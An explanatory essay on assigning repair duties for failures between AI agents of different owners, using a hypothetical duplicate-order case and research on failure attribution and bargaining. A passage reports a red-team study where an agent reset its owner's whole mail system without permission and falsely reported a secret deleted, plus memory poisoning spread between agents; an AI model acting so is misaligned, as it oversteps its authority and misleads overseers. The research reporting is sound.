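# Who must fix a failure between AI agents that belong to different owners

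## Why a failure between two agents can leave nobody to repair it

An AI agent is software in which a language model plans and takes actions over several steps, using tools or other agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, describes a loop in which the software plans how to make progress, acts through its tools, observes the result and repeats. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers, process claims and negotiate prices. When one company's agent deals with another's, both agents may do what their owners specified and still cause harm together.

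The fault in such a case lies in the interface, meaning everything through which two agents affect each other: messages, formats, timing, permissions, shared data and unstated assumptions. The definition is this wide because agents can affect each other without exchanging a message. Reid and colleagues recount an episode from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents built on several companies' models share a digital workspace. In mid-2025 one agent invented a contact list of 93 people. A second agent, asked to look the list up, created an empty file named after it. Other agents found the file and took it as proof that the list was real. Four of them spent four days searching for the list, while humans repeatedly told them it did not exist.

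When two companies' agents deal with each other directly, each agent has a component owner, the organisation that controls it and can change it. Often there is no integrator, an organisation that connects agents or components from several suppliers into one working system. An investigator may then reach an interaction-level diagnosis, a finding that the failure came from how two or more parts combined, though each part met its own specification. Nobody is responsible for acting on that diagnosis unless there is an interface owner, a party named in advance as responsible for keeping the interface working and getting its faults repaired.

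Few authors have written directly about who must repair an interface between AI agents. Most of the evidence comes from experiments on related questions, and much of the reasoning is borrowed from law and older industries or is argument without evidence.

### The duplicate orders

In a hypothetical case, Company A runs a buying agent that resends an order if no confirmation arrives within 30 seconds. Company B runs a selling agent that takes up to 45 seconds to confirm at busy times and treats every message as a new order. On a quiet day, the confirmation arrives in time. On a busy day, A's agent waits 30 seconds, receives no confirmation and sends the order again. B's agent confirms the first message a few seconds later and then starts work on the second.

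The result is 200 duplicate orders a month. Each costs $40, of which A bears $15, B $10 and an outside carrier $15.

Both agents meet their specifications. An engineer who tests A's agent against a simulated seller that answers in ten seconds will find nothing wrong, and neither will an engineer who sends B's agent one order at a time. Reid and colleagues point out that agents that are safe individually do not necessarily form a safe system, and they recommend testing the assembled system under realistic conditions. They also cite a study that attributed roughly one in three failures of multi-agent systems to miscoordination between agents. That category is broader than failures like the duplicate orders, since it includes agents that plainly made a mistake, so the figure shows only that trouble between agents is common.

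Several small changes would stop the duplicates. A could make its agent wait a minute before resending an order. B could have its agent acknowledge each order at once and confirm it later. Or A could attach the same order number to every resend and B could discard repeats, but this requires both companies because B's agent can't tell a resend from a second order for the same goods without the number. Finding the change that costs the three companies least is a separate calculation.

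### Four questions that people run together

When the duplicates are discovered, somebody will ask whose fault they are. That question includes at least four others: who caused the failure, who pays for it, who must make the change that stops it, and who can make that change. Liability is a legal obligation to compensate someone for harm, while a remediation duty is an obligation to make a change that stops a failure from recurring. A company can have either without the other.

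The cause of a failure is hard to determine even when only one agent is involved. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which six agents had their own virtual machines, email accounts and access to chat servers, and twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make them misbehave. Each agent had an owner, the person who configured it and held administrative control. In the first case study, a non-owner asked an agent named Ash to keep a secret. Ash had no tool for deleting individual emails, so it reset the whole mail set-up without its owner's knowledge. It then reported that the secret was gone, although the underlying data could still be recovered.

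Shapira and colleagues then list five parties who might be at fault: the non-owner who made the request, the agent that carried it out, the owner who had not configured access controls, the developers of the agent framework, who had given the agent unrestricted power to run commands on its machine, and the company that had trained a model that gave way to this sort of escalation. They do not pick one, because they argue that the answer depends on whether one asks how people assign blame, how blame ought to be assigned in principle, or how courts decide fault.

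All three of those are about blame. The list of people who could stop the same thing happening again is different. The owner could restrict access, the framework developers could ship a safer default, and the model company could train the model differently, but the non-owner who set off the failure has nothing to repair. This second list is inferred from their case, and they did not test any of the repairs. The case also involves one agent and one human, so it documents unclear responsibility but not a failure between two companies' agents. Another episode in the study is closer to that kind of failure. A non-owner planted in one agent's memory a link to a "constitution", a document of rules that outsiders could keep editing, and the agent passed the link to a second agent without being asked. Whoever looks after the second agent then has a problem that began in the first agent's memory.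 Shapira and colleagues judge that when one agent's action triggers another's, accountability becomes diffuse in a way that has no clear precedent in traditional software.

The people who pay for a failure may have had no part in causing it. Reid and colleagues cite research on German petrol stations, where margins in markets with two or three competitors rose by roughly 36% after the stations adopted pricing algorithms. The algorithms had no explicit channel for communicating and were not built on language models. Drivers paid the higher margins, and the stations, which could have changed the algorithms, were better off leaving them alone.

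A procedure for settling who pays may not settle who must make a change. In an invented example from Reid and colleagues, a company authorises its procurement agent to spend up to $20,000, then realises it meant $10,000 and lowers the limit partway through a negotiation lasting several days. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new one. The buyer's practical recourse is the marketplace's dispute process, which can decide whether this purchase stands. To prevent another such purchase, the buyer could make its agent seek confirmation before committing, or the marketplace could add a cooling-off period, though nothing in the example obliges the marketplace to do so.

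The ability to repair a failure can sit with a party outside the transaction. Engineers at Eon, a cloud data company, made three of their own specialist agents reachable through A2A (Agent2Agent), an open standard for messages between agents. Their account, the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*, reports that the protocol did not carry the identity of the person asking a question, or enough information about an answer's source for a second person to check it. Eon owned every agent involved, so it could work around these gaps in its own software. But it has to persuade the people who maintain the specification to close them for everyone who uses the standard.

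For the duplicate orders, each of the four questions has a different answer. A's 30 seconds and B's 45 seconds together caused the failure, though neither number is wrong by itself. A, B and the carrier all pay for it, and the carrier pays as much as A and more than B. Either A or B can stop it alone, but the carrier can't because it controls neither agent. Nobody has a duty to act unless a contract or law imposes one.

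### How the power to repair shrinks

How hard it is to get out of that position depends on who has authority over both sides. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by the minimum common governance that binds any two interacting agents. They based this analytical scheme on published research and conversations with industry. It is useful here because it also specifies who can act on each failure.

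Reid and colleagues use the term "singular governance" for systems in which one organisation governs every agent. If the buying and selling agents belonged to two departments of one firm, a manager above both could order either change, or both, and quickly settle who must act. But they note that an "organisation" can be any unit with governing authority, down to a team, so two divisions that run their own affairs may in practice be in the same position as separate companies. A firm can also wrongly believe that it controls the whole system. When a customer starts using an agent to deal with a service designed for humans, the system gains a second, independently governed agent. B may well have designed its selling agent for human buyers, who seldom repeat an order after half a minute.

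Federated governance covers several organisations that deploy agents into a shared environment under agreed rules. The participants may write the rules together, or a mediating party such as a marketplace may set them. Each company can still change its own agent but no longer the other's. In exchange, it gains a framework, which Reid and colleagues divide into an agreement that binds the companies and an infrastructure that carries the messages. The agreement between A and B could define what counts as a new order, require the two companies to test their agents together, and set out how to settle disputes. The infrastructure could refuse any order that arrives without an order number.

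Agents that share a message format can still misunderstand each other. Reid and colleagues warn that a field labelled "deadline" or "authorised" can have different operational meanings on each side even when both agents fill it in correctly. The failure goes unnoticed because each agent acts on its own interpretation. In the case of the duplicate orders, A's agent treats a pause as a lost message, while to B's agent it only means a busy afternoon. Mistakes are also harder to undo between companies. Once A's agent has committed A to a purchase, A cannot reverse it alone, and the available remedies (cooperation, a contractual dispute process, the courts) work at human speed.

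In open environments the agents share no framework. Each organisation governs its own agent, and Reid and colleagues advise it to treat every counterparty as potentially hostile. It can narrow what its agent can do, or adopt voluntary standards and hope that enough others do too. Those standards need public infrastructure, such as registries that tie an agent to an accountable owner, and this is largely immature. Here, A could lengthen its own timeout or stop buying from B, but it could not require anything of B and might not know which company owned B's agent.

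So a company can at first change both ends of the link, then only its own end and whatever the shared rules cover, and finally only its own end. In the duplicate orders case, changing its own end happens to be enough for A, because a longer wait would fix the problem. Neither company alone could make the repair that relies on order numbers.

### How often agents of different companies meet

As of mid-2026, AI agents with different owners are not often designed to interact. Reid and colleagues consulted people at online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and agent startups, and found that deliberate coordination between agents was rare even inside a single organisation. Agents that faced the public mostly did narrow jobs under strict guardrails, often with only one agent active at a time. The cross-company cases they describe tend to have people on one side. For now, agents from the company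 Pactum negotiate with people at Walmart's suppliers, and HappyRobot's agents negotiate freight rates with carriers who are largely human. Software from different companies already interacts where no conversation is needed, as when retailers' automated pricing systems respond to competitors' live prices many times a day.

Most of the other evidence concerns the means of connecting agents rather than actual connections. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) announced in April that more than 150 organisations supported the standard and that several industries had it in production. Rijo's *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (2026) reports that the cloud services of Google, Amazon and Microsoft offered native support by November, but a caption in the same article puts actual use at only 5 of 22 AI firms. An organisation can support the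 standard without having a live link to another company. Eon runs A2A in production, but between agents that it owns.

Mastercard also launched a service in June that lets AI agents complete transactions among themselves (PYMNTS, *Mastercard Enables AI Agents to Pay Each Other*, 2026). The evidence for personal agents is anecdotal. Hylak's *Agent to Agent communication is coming. How will it work?* (2026) reproduces a post by someone whose agent asked their sister's agent for her Netflix code. PYMNTS's *AI Competitors Team to Prevent Agentic Fragmentation* (2026) reported that rival AI companies were still working together on protocols for agents in late November. These sources don't count the live links between companies, but they suggest that many of the interfaces are still being designed, which is the easiest time to decide who will repair them.

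### Why each owner can prove that its own part works

Suppose A complains to B about the duplicates and encloses its log, which shows that A waited 30 seconds without a confirmation and then resent the message, as specified. B replies with its own log, which shows that it sent the confirmation after 41 seconds, within the permitted 45, and that it received two messages and created two orders. Both logs are accurate. Each company has shown that its own part works, and each has a reason to stop there, because whichever company makes the change has to pay for it and may seem to admit fault.

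Reid and colleagues anticipate this deadlock and advise companies that share an environment to agree in advance on an authoritative way to resolve disputes, so that "symmetric claims" from each side that its agent acted correctly do not block recovery. They offer this as a precaution and do not describe an actual dispute between two companies' agents that deadlocked. The expectation that such disputes will deadlock is therefore based on reasoning, though that reasoning depends on little more than two accurate logs and a cost that neither side wants to bear.

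Better logs might not help. Reid and colleagues distinguish three reasons why an investigator may fail to trace a harm to its cause. The record may be incomplete, which is likely when each company keeps its own half. The record may be complete but the decisive step hard to identify. Or there may be no decisive step, because the harm emerged from many individually reasonable actions, which they call diffuse causation. Record-keeping addresses the first two problems, but they conclude that when causation is diffuse, one can attribute the outcome only to the participating agents together. A perfect joint log of the duplicate orders would show what happened to the second order, but it would not show that either company in particular was responsible.

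The best evidence on whether capable agents will notice the mismatch and fix it themselves comes from *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026), a Salesforce-led study of more than 2,500 recorded runs across 488 scenarios, from legal work to contract negotiation. Each agent acted for a different person or organisation and ran in its own sealed environment with private documents and credentials, so the agents could communicate only by message. They ran on recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. No agent in any run went back to a source to test another agent's factual claim, and nothing in the protocol reconciled what the two agents held to be true or what they entered in their records. In one kind of failure, an agent named the right machine in its written account of a security incident but entered a decoy in the field that counted.

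In runs that passed, agents compared the text with each other before filing it. One explained that it did this "so our two copies reconcile line by line". So current models can make this check, though not dependably. These are laboratory scenarios, and many of the recorded failures involve an agent that simply did its job badly, so the category is broader than failures in which every part met its specification. But the finding applies to the duplicate orders in one respect. If agents do not check each other's statements unprompted, A's agent is unlikely to ask whether B already has the order, and B's agent is unlikely to ask whether A meant to order twice.

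Shekkizhar and colleagues also found that using a single score for the overall outcome counted tasks as complete but missed failures of coordination and checking. A company that watches only its headline figures will miss the same kinds of failure. B's sales report would count each duplicate as a sale, at least until the goods came back, and A's report would show every order as delivered. To find the fault, someone has to compare the two companies' records, and neither A nor B has given anyone that job.

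## Turning a diagnosis into a repair request

If A and B do give someone that job, an investigator who compares the two logs will soon see the mismatch. "The timings do not match" is a correct diagnosis, but it doesn't specify who should do what. To request a fix, the investigator writes a repair request, which is a written finding that identifies the interface fault, the possible changes, who can make each one, and the test that shows the fault is gone.

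To write one, the investigator needs seven things, roughly in this order:

1. records from both companies, joined into one sequence of events
2. the verified identity of each agent and its owner
3. the combination of behaviours that produced the failure
4. the requirement on the whole system that this combination broke
5. every change that would restore the requirement
6. who can make each change
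7. a test of closure, which shows that the fault has gone

The list as a whole is based on reasoning about what the recipient of a request would need. Experiments with AI agents support several items, and research on accident investigation explains why people tend to skip some of them.

### Joining the records

Reid and colleagues call the usual obstacle a broken attribution chain. When an interaction between agents from different organisations fails, nobody can reconstruct what happened because the two sides' records do not connect. Even if both logs are excellent, A's log does not record what B's agent was doing between receiving the order and confirming it, and B's log does not record A's 30-second timer. Nugteren finds the same gap in incident reporting in *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, a policy brief from the Canadian research institute Mila. Each provider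 reports only what its own logs show, so no report covers the interaction.

Reid and colleagues propose three remedies, all within a framework the companies share. A shared identity system ties each agent to an owner that any counterparty can verify. Without it, the trace may lead to an agent that belongs to no participant. Each company signs the record of what its own agents did. A common log makes any later alteration visible, so neither company has to trust the other's copy.

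Each company also has to record correctly who or what took each action. Reid and colleagues advise against letting an agent work under its user's credentials. If A's agent places orders under a purchasing clerk's login, the clerk's name will appear in the joined record, and the investigator may look for a human habit as the cause instead of a timer.

A signature here is a cryptographic mark that only the holder of a secret key can produce and anyone can check. If B signs its log entry for the confirmation it sent after 41 seconds, B can't later disown the entry and A can't alter it unnoticed. But the signature doesn't prove that B's agent sent the confirmation at the recorded time. Reid and colleagues say it only commits the participant to the accuracy of the record. By the same reasoning, it doesn't show that the log is complete, that B's clock was right or that B's agent had authority to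 act. If the entry is false, though, A can use the signature to hold B accountable for it.

Signed logs also have to line up. In the duplicate orders case, A's two messages look identical, so the investigator needs a separate number on each message to tell which of B's entries answers which of A's. The clocks must agree to within a second or so, since the whole fault lies in the 11 seconds between A's resend and B's confirmation. (Whether a company must keep its log and hand it over is a question of duties after an incident.)

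Some evidence suggests that failures are harder to diagnose from an incomplete record. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 220 failed runs from three agent systems and asked language models to name the component and step at fault. With the full record, a method that let the model search through it named the right component in 65.9% of cases and the right step in 30.3%. When they removed the agents' inputs and the description of the system, leaving mainly the outputs, the figures fell to about 54% and 17%. They also examined 184 failures in Who&When, an older collection that records only outputs, and judged that in at least 21% of them a developer could not reliably say what had gone wrong. This is indirect evidence about failures between two companies, because Chen and colleagues removed part of every agent's record rather than all of one side's record.

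### How well automated diagnosis works

Once the record is complete, software might be able to find the fault in it. Most research on this tries to identify the agent at fault. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) defined the problem in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* and built the Who&When collection from the failures of 127 multi-agent systems. Their best accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the responsible agent and 14.2% for identifying the step, and some methods did worse than random guessing.

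Newer methods have improved on those figures. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) raised accuracy by filtering out irrelevant parts of the log before a model judged it. *BLADE* (2026) reports the highest average step accuracy of the methods it compared across five sets of failures.

| Study | Conditions | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 184 failures, outputs only | 53.5% | 14.2% |
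| Chen and colleagues | 220 failures, full records and reruns | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* | average over two sets | 72.3% | 50.0% |
| *BLADE* | average over five sets | 66.8% | 57.6% |

The rows use different failures and different models, so they don't form a trend line. Chen and colleagues used models such as Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which newer models have overtaken, and today's best would probably do better. Still, even the best of these methods misses the step in about two cases out of five. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also found that every method it compared was markedly less accurate at identifying the step than at identifying the agent. A repair request needs the step, because an engineer can't fix the failure knowing only that B's agent caused it.

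There are also reasons to distrust the scores. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) examined a newer benchmark whose makers planted an error in each run. In one part, the agent's written reasoning always stopped at the planted error, so a rule that picked the last step with any reasoning found the error 99.7% of the time without analysing the failure. The human answers are unreliable too. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, re-examined 29 failures from Who&When and thought the official answer uncertain in 14. GPT-5 agreed with the official step 53% of the time on the clear cases and 7% on the uncertain ones. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats such disagreement as reasonable, since annotators may start from different assumptions about how the agents should have done the task.

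Nugteren cites the 2025 results, and the more than 30 hours that annotators needed, to argue that providers can't be expected to diagnose multi-agent failures alone. The argument is sound for isolated providers, but diagnosing a single failure takes less time than the hours suggest. Zhang's three annotators spent a total of about 84 hours on 184 failures, or about 27 minutes per failure. A company that loses thousands of dollars a month to the same fault can afford to have someone spend an afternoon diagnosing it, provided that person can see both logs.

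### When there is no culprit to name

More seriously, the question these systems answer may have no answer at an interface. Zhang and colleagues set Z(τ) = 1 if a run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. They call a mistake by agent i at step t a decisive error if replacing it with a correct action, and letting the later steps adjust, changes Z from 1 to 0. If a run has several decisive errors, they choose the earliest.

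Under a strict reading of the definition, no action in the duplicate-order case qualifies, because none was a mistake under either company's specification. A looser reading would cover any action whose replacement would have prevented the duplicate, which includes both A's resend and B's creation of the second order. A is then the culprit only because the tie-breaking rule selects the earlier action, and the resend came first. B's 30 seconds of silence doesn't count under either reading, because silence isn't an action.

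Chen and colleagues use a more forgiving rule. If a later component was supposed to catch a mistake and missed it, they attribute the failure to that component. This rule suits a system in which somebody has assigned the checking, but nobody has assigned it between A and B.

So the investigator has to describe a combination of A's short wait, B's slow confirmations and B's treatment of every message as new. Removing any one of these stops the duplicates. The investigator then has to write down the requirement that the combination broke. *TRACE* (2026) shows how precise this can be when one organisation owns everything. One of its planted faults is an instruction file that lets an agent use the ordinary payment route for invoices under $50,000, when company policy sets the limit at $25,000. The fault record lists the file, the section, the wrong text, the right text, the policy document that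 sets the limit and an invoice of $45,000 that triggers the failure.

Almost all of that also applies to an interface, except the policy document. No document with authority over both companies determines whose specification must change. The investigator therefore has to state a requirement for the two agents together, such as "one purchase produces one order", and get both companies to accept it. If they won't, they disagree about what the interface is for, and log analysis can't resolve that.

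### Why investigations stop before the interface

Long before AI agents, safety researchers noticed that investigators tend to find the causes they can do something about. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer, made this argument in *Human Error and the Problem of Causality in Analysis of Accidents* (1990). Every cause has causes of its own, so anyone tracing an accident backwards needs a rule for when to stop. Rasmussen argued that in practice people stop when they run out of information, reach a familiar kind of abnormal event that seems to explain the accident, or reach something they know how to fix.

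An investigator at A could stop because A's log ends, because "the supplier was slow to confirm" is a familiar explanation, or because A can complain to B, which is a remedy of sorts.

Rasmussen's argument was conceptual, but Jonas Lundberg, Carl Rollenhagen and Erik Hollnagel later found something like it in practice. For *What You Find Is Not Always What You Fix* (2010), they interviewed 22 accident investigators from several fields in Sweden. Many investigations stopped at "preventable causes", the level at which a practical remedy was already available, when ideally they would have found the causes and then recommended remedies for them. Most of the pressures behind this came from the organisations and conditions in which the investigators worked, and fewer from faulty thinking.

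Both works concern human investigators in older industries. Applying them to AI agents is an inference, though a straightforward one. If nobody owns an interface, nobody is responsible for receiving a finding about it, so the finding is likely to be lost or reduced to a complaint about one agent.

If a repair request form requires an addressee, a busy investigator will leave out any fault that lacks one. The request should therefore list the changes needed before the people who can make them. An entry such as "change the shared message format; nobody currently has authority to do this" is awkward, but it keeps a record of the change.

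### Listing changes instead of culprits

Experiments give good support to part of the argument that all this trouble comes from looking for someone to blame, and that a diagnosis can be acted on as soon as it lists the points where a change would help.

DoVer, a debugging method from Ma and colleagues, takes a failed run, proposes a faulty step, edits the message or plan at that point and reruns the agents from there, leaving everything earlier unchanged. If the run now succeeds, the edit counts as a repair. The method rescued 18% of failures on one set of tasks, 28% on another, and 49% on mathematics problems in a different agent framework. Several different edits could each rescue the same run, and one example shows why. A supervising agent told a browsing agent to click on a control that did not exist, and the browsing agent clicked on an unrelated one instead of reporting the problem.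 The question of which agent caused the failure has no useful answer, but a developer can still ask for clearer instructions or for a browsing agent that reports missing controls.

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) had already tried repairs of this sort in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, which sorts failures from seven agent frameworks into a taxonomy with misalignment between agents as one of the main categories. One change to a workflow raised success by 9.4%, but isolated fixes were often not enough.

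*BRIDGE* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring the effect of a repair at the interface itself. It starts with a list of the facts that each agent must give another. As the agents work, a controller program checks, before delivering each message, whether any fact is missing, went to the wrong agent, or arrived but wasn't used. It can then, for example, ask the sender for the fact or add it to the message. To learn which repairs are worth making, Su and colleagues planted faults in recorded runs and continued each run twice, once with a repair and once without. The controller makes only those repairs whose benefits outweighed their drawbacks in these trials. If the fact is still missing, the controller delivers the original message.

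Success on one benchmark rose from 63.3% to 75.6% with one model and from 68.9% to 77.8% with another. Trying to repair every gap the controller found seemed to do harm, as success with the first model dropped to 56.7%, lower than with no repairs. It dropped to the same figure when the controller skipped the check after a repair. These two drops are on the edge of statistical significance (p-values of 0.063 and 0.070), and the evidence for the improvements is stronger. Of the repairs that the controller passed over, 87.5% would have left the outcome unchanged.

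A list of change points is useful only after somebody has tested its entries. The experiments differ from A and B's situation because one team controls the entire set-up. Su's controller can therefore read every message and hold any of them back, and Ma's method can rewind the whole system and run it again. Even with that control, DoVer edited only plans and messages, because improving an agent's own abilities would have meant rebuilding it. A can't rewind B's agent and may not know what B can change.

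The reply also leaves out who has a duty to act. It lists three possible changes, so A can point to the one that B could make, and B can point to one that A could make. Listing changes instead of culprits may only replace an argument about blame with one about whose change would take less work. That argument is easier to settle because it depends on engineering effort instead of guilt, but the list won't settle it unless someone has the job of choosing a change.

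### Showing that the fault has gone

If somebody makes a change and the duplicate doesn't appear when the agents run again, that isn't enough to show that the change worked, though it might be with ordinary software. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) reran 536 failed runs from three agent frameworks from the start without changing anything, and the same failure came back only 68% of the time. Someone who had made a useless change and rerun the task once would therefore have had about a one in three chance of seeing the original failure disappear.

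Given up to three fresh attempts without any repair, 6.9% of the failed runs also succeeded. When Luan and colleagues repeated 54 successful runs three times each, 39 failed at least once.

A correct final answer can hide an unrepaired fault. One task asked how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve between 2014 and 2023. The agents never got the weather data. In one rerun they guessed 30% from general historical patterns, and the benchmark's checker accepted it.

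To get round this, Luan and colleagues replayed the recorded events up to a suspicious step and intervened only there. A single intervention repaired 20.15% of the failures, compared with 3.73% when the step was chosen at random. They tested the choice of step and the advice given at that step together, so the gain may come from either. The repair rate is still low, so a plausible diagnosis may not lead to a working repair.

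The test for closing a repair request should fail before the change and pass after it. It should force the conditions that cause the fault instead of waiting for them, and check both the mechanism and the result. A few runs are enough if A's timer is ordinary code. But if a language model decides whether to resend, even 100 runs without a failure are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a fault that recurs in up to 3% of cases.

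### The request for the duplicate orders

A complete request might read as follows. The details beyond the original example are invented.

*Repair request: duplicate orders between A's buying agent and B's selling agent. To the engineer responsible for each agent. No interface owner exists, so both companies receive the same text.*

1. *Records.* Signed logs from A and B for one month, matched by message number, with clocks that agree to within a second. They show 200 purchases that A's agent sent twice and for which B's agent created two orders.
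2. *Agents.* A controls the buying agent and B controls the selling agent. Both companies have confirmed the identities and the versions in use that month. The carrier controls neither agent.
3. *Combination.* A's agent resends an order if 30 seconds pass without a confirmation. B's agent takes up to 45 seconds to confirm at busy times and treats every message as a new order. When B takes longer than 30 seconds, one purchase becomes two orders.
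4. *Broken requirement.* One purchase by A's agent must produce exactly one order at B, for any confirmation time up to 45 seconds. The breaches cost $8,000 a month, of which A bears $3,000, B $2,000 and the carrier $3,000.
5. *Possible changes.* Any one of these would be enough:
   - (a) A's agent waits 60 seconds before it resends.
   - (b) B's agent sends a receipt within five seconds, in a form that stops A's timer, and confirms the order later.
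   - (c) A's agent puts the same order number on every resend, and B's agent discards repeats.
6. *Who can make them.* A can make change (a) alone. B can make change (b) alone. Change (c) needs both.
7. *Test of closure.* Using test copies of both agents, delay B's confirmation by 20, 35 and 45 seconds and make 100 purchases at each delay. Before the change, the two longer delays must produce duplicates. After it, 300 purchases must produce 300 orders. Next, have A's agent deliberately buy the same goods twice, 35 seconds apart, and check that B creates both orders. Finally, compare the live logs for a month that includes at least 200 confirmations slower than 30 seconds. They must show no duplicates.

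*A and B should each reply within ten working days, saying which change they will make and by when, or why they will make none.*

The test includes a deliberate double purchase because a bad repair could merge two orders that A meant to place separately. It has a condition on slow confirmations because the fault might not appear in a month with few of them, even if nobody had repaired it. The versions matter because Su and colleagues found that their lessons about useful repairs with one model did not carry over to another, so a new model in either agent is a reason to rerun the test.

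Which changes are sufficient depends on how the requirement is worded. The current wording covers only slow confirmations. If A and B also want protection against lost confirmations, changes (a) and (b) are not enough, because A's agent will eventually resend the order and B's agent will again treat it as new. Only the shared order number prevents that. An investigator who went straight from the mismatch to "make the timeout longer" would have ended the 200 duplicates but left a rarer version of the same fault.

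### Requests that nobody can carry out

"Improve coordination between the agents" is a typical bad request. It isn't addressed to either company and includes no test of whether the repair worked, so both companies can agree to it and do nothing. Verbs such as "review", "monitor" and "align" are a warning sign, because a company can do all three without changing its agent.

Other bad requests look better but are still flawed. "B's agent is too slow" is addressed to B but doesn't specify a change, and B can truthfully answer that 41 seconds is within its limit. Asking the carrier to stop delivering duplicates won't help, because the carrier sees only two valid orders. "Set the timeout to 60 seconds" is clear, but unless the request also states the requirement behind that number, nobody at A will know to revisit it when B's limit rises to 90. "No complaints for a month" is a poor test because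 an unrepaired interface can pass it in a slow season. A test that uses A's agent and a simulated seller has the same flaw as the testing that originally missed the fault.

Even a good repair request can be weakened before it reaches the engineer. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) studies how restrictions weaken as agents hand work to one another. A summary can turn an instruction to stop into a caveat, and a named duty can become an optional check when an agent passes on an unresolved approval. The study concerns tasks that agents pass along, but repair requests would face the same risk at a company whose agents sort and summarise incoming tickets. For example, "B's agent must discard repeats" could reach B's engineer as a note that B may want to look into repeat orders.

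## Choosing who should own an interface

The repair request for the duplicate orders went to two engineers, and either can reply that the other company could make a change instead. Naming an interface owner makes one company responsible for getting the failure fixed, so that company can't give this reply. The owner can change its own agent, pay another company to change theirs, or use a contractual right to demand the change.

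Economists and lawyers have studied this kind of choice for decades, mostly in cases involving farmers, factories and employees. Applying their theories to the owners of AI agents rests on argument, and the recent papers on AI agents add models and principles but no data from real disputes.

### Six candidates

A link between two companies' agents has six plausible owners. Two are the company whose agent makes the call (A) and the company whose agent receives it (B). The others are an integrator, the marketplace or platform where the agents connect, the protocol steward (the body that maintains a communication standard used by many owners), and a third party that the companies appoint to own the link. The entries below are judgements based on what each party normally controls.

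| Candidate | Power to change the interface | Sight of both sides | Cost of repair | Exposure to the loss | Still there in a year? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calling agent's owner | Its own end | Its own log only | $50,000 for A | High | While it keeps buying |
| Called agent's owner | Its own end, for all callers | Its own log, across many callers | $30,000 for B | Moderate | While it keeps selling |
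| Integrator | Whatever it built between the agents | Both, during the project | Low during the project, high later | Low unless a contract adds some | Often not |
| Marketplace or platform | Entry rules and message checks | All messages, but not the agents' workings | Low per pair | Lost fees and reputation | Probably |
| Protocol steward | The standard, but nobody's software | Neither | High once, low per pair | None | Probably |
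| Appointed third party | Only what the contract grants | Whatever both sides hand over | Its fee, plus another party's repair | None unless a contract adds some | While somebody pays it |

No candidate does well on everything. An integrator is best placed to own the interface on the day it connects the agents, but poorly placed after its team has left. A marketplace is a strong candidate where one exists, because it can reject any order that lacks an order number. A and B deal directly, without an integrator or a marketplace, so the remaining candidates are the two companies, the steward and a third party they would have to appoint.

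Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, concludes that responsibility lies downstream, with whoever accepts what another party sends. The argument is based on Promise Theory, an account of cooperation between independent actors, which starts from the rule that no actor can make a promise on another's behalf. The principle doesn't settle which of the two companies is responsible, because in a two-way exchange each is downstream of the other. B's agent accepted the second order, so B looks responsible. But A's agent received B's confirmations, and Burgess also holds that a receiver must secure what it needs, if necessary from several suppliers, so A looks responsible too.

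The rule about promises is more useful for judging the appointed third party. A third party can promise to compare the logs and run the closure test, but it can promise that B's agent will discard repeats only if B has given it the power to make that change.

### What a repair is worth over one year

Over a year, the duplicates cost $96,000, of which A bears $36,000, B $24,000 and the carrier $36,000. Suppose that a full repair, meeting the requirement in the repair request, would cost $50,000 if A made it or $30,000 if B did. These invented figures are much higher than the cost of editing a timer because A's agent uses the same timer with every supplier, so A would have to retest all those links, while B would have to build a new kind of receipt.

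A would spend $50,000 to save $36,000, and B would spend $30,000 to save $24,000, so neither company will repair the fault alone. Yet $30,000 of work by B would prevent $96,000 of losses.

The result depends on the one-year horizon. B's repair would pay for itself in 15 months and A's in about 17, so a company would have reason to act alone if it were sure of two more years' trade, but not if it expected to replace its agent or change its supplier next spring. A candidate's likely lifespan therefore matters as much as its engineering costs.

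### Why A might not simply pay B

If A paid B slightly more than $6,000, B would come out ahead, because the payment plus its own $24,000 saving would exceed the $30,000 cost of the repair. A would gain from any payment below $36,000. Together the two companies save $60,000 and spend $30,000, so they have $30,000 to share. The carrier saves another $36,000 without doing anything.

The economist Ronald Coase gave the classic analysis of such bargains in *The Problem of Social Cost* (Coase, 1960). He describes a cattle-raiser whose steers stray onto a neighbouring farmer's crops. Adding a third steer destroys another $3 worth of crops. If the cattle-raiser has to pay for the damage, keeping that steer costs an extra $3. If not, the farmer will offer up to $3 for its removal, so keeping it means giving up $3. Either way, the cattle-raiser keeps the third steer only if it earns at least $3 more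 than its other costs, so the law determines who pays but doesn't change the size of the herd.

That holds only if bargaining is free, which Coase called "a very unrealistic assumption". Somebody has to find the right party, explain the terms, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that the other side keeps to it. People strike a bargain only when they gain more from it than all of this costs. Other economists later turned the costless case into the "Coase theorem", but *The Coase Theorem at Sixty* (Medema, 2020) argues that Coase never meant to propose a theorem and used costless negotiation as a convenient fiction to expose errors in earlier economics.

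For A and B, the bargain fails if making it costs more than $30,000. A would have to find someone at B with authority over the agent, persuade them that the logs show a real fault, agree on a price, and then check that the receipts keep arriving. That should cost less than $30,000, so the bargain is feasible. But if every figure in the example were a tenth as large, the companies would have only $3,000 to share, and a few meetings between engineers and lawyers would use it up. Bargaining is therefore least likely to work for small, frequent faults.

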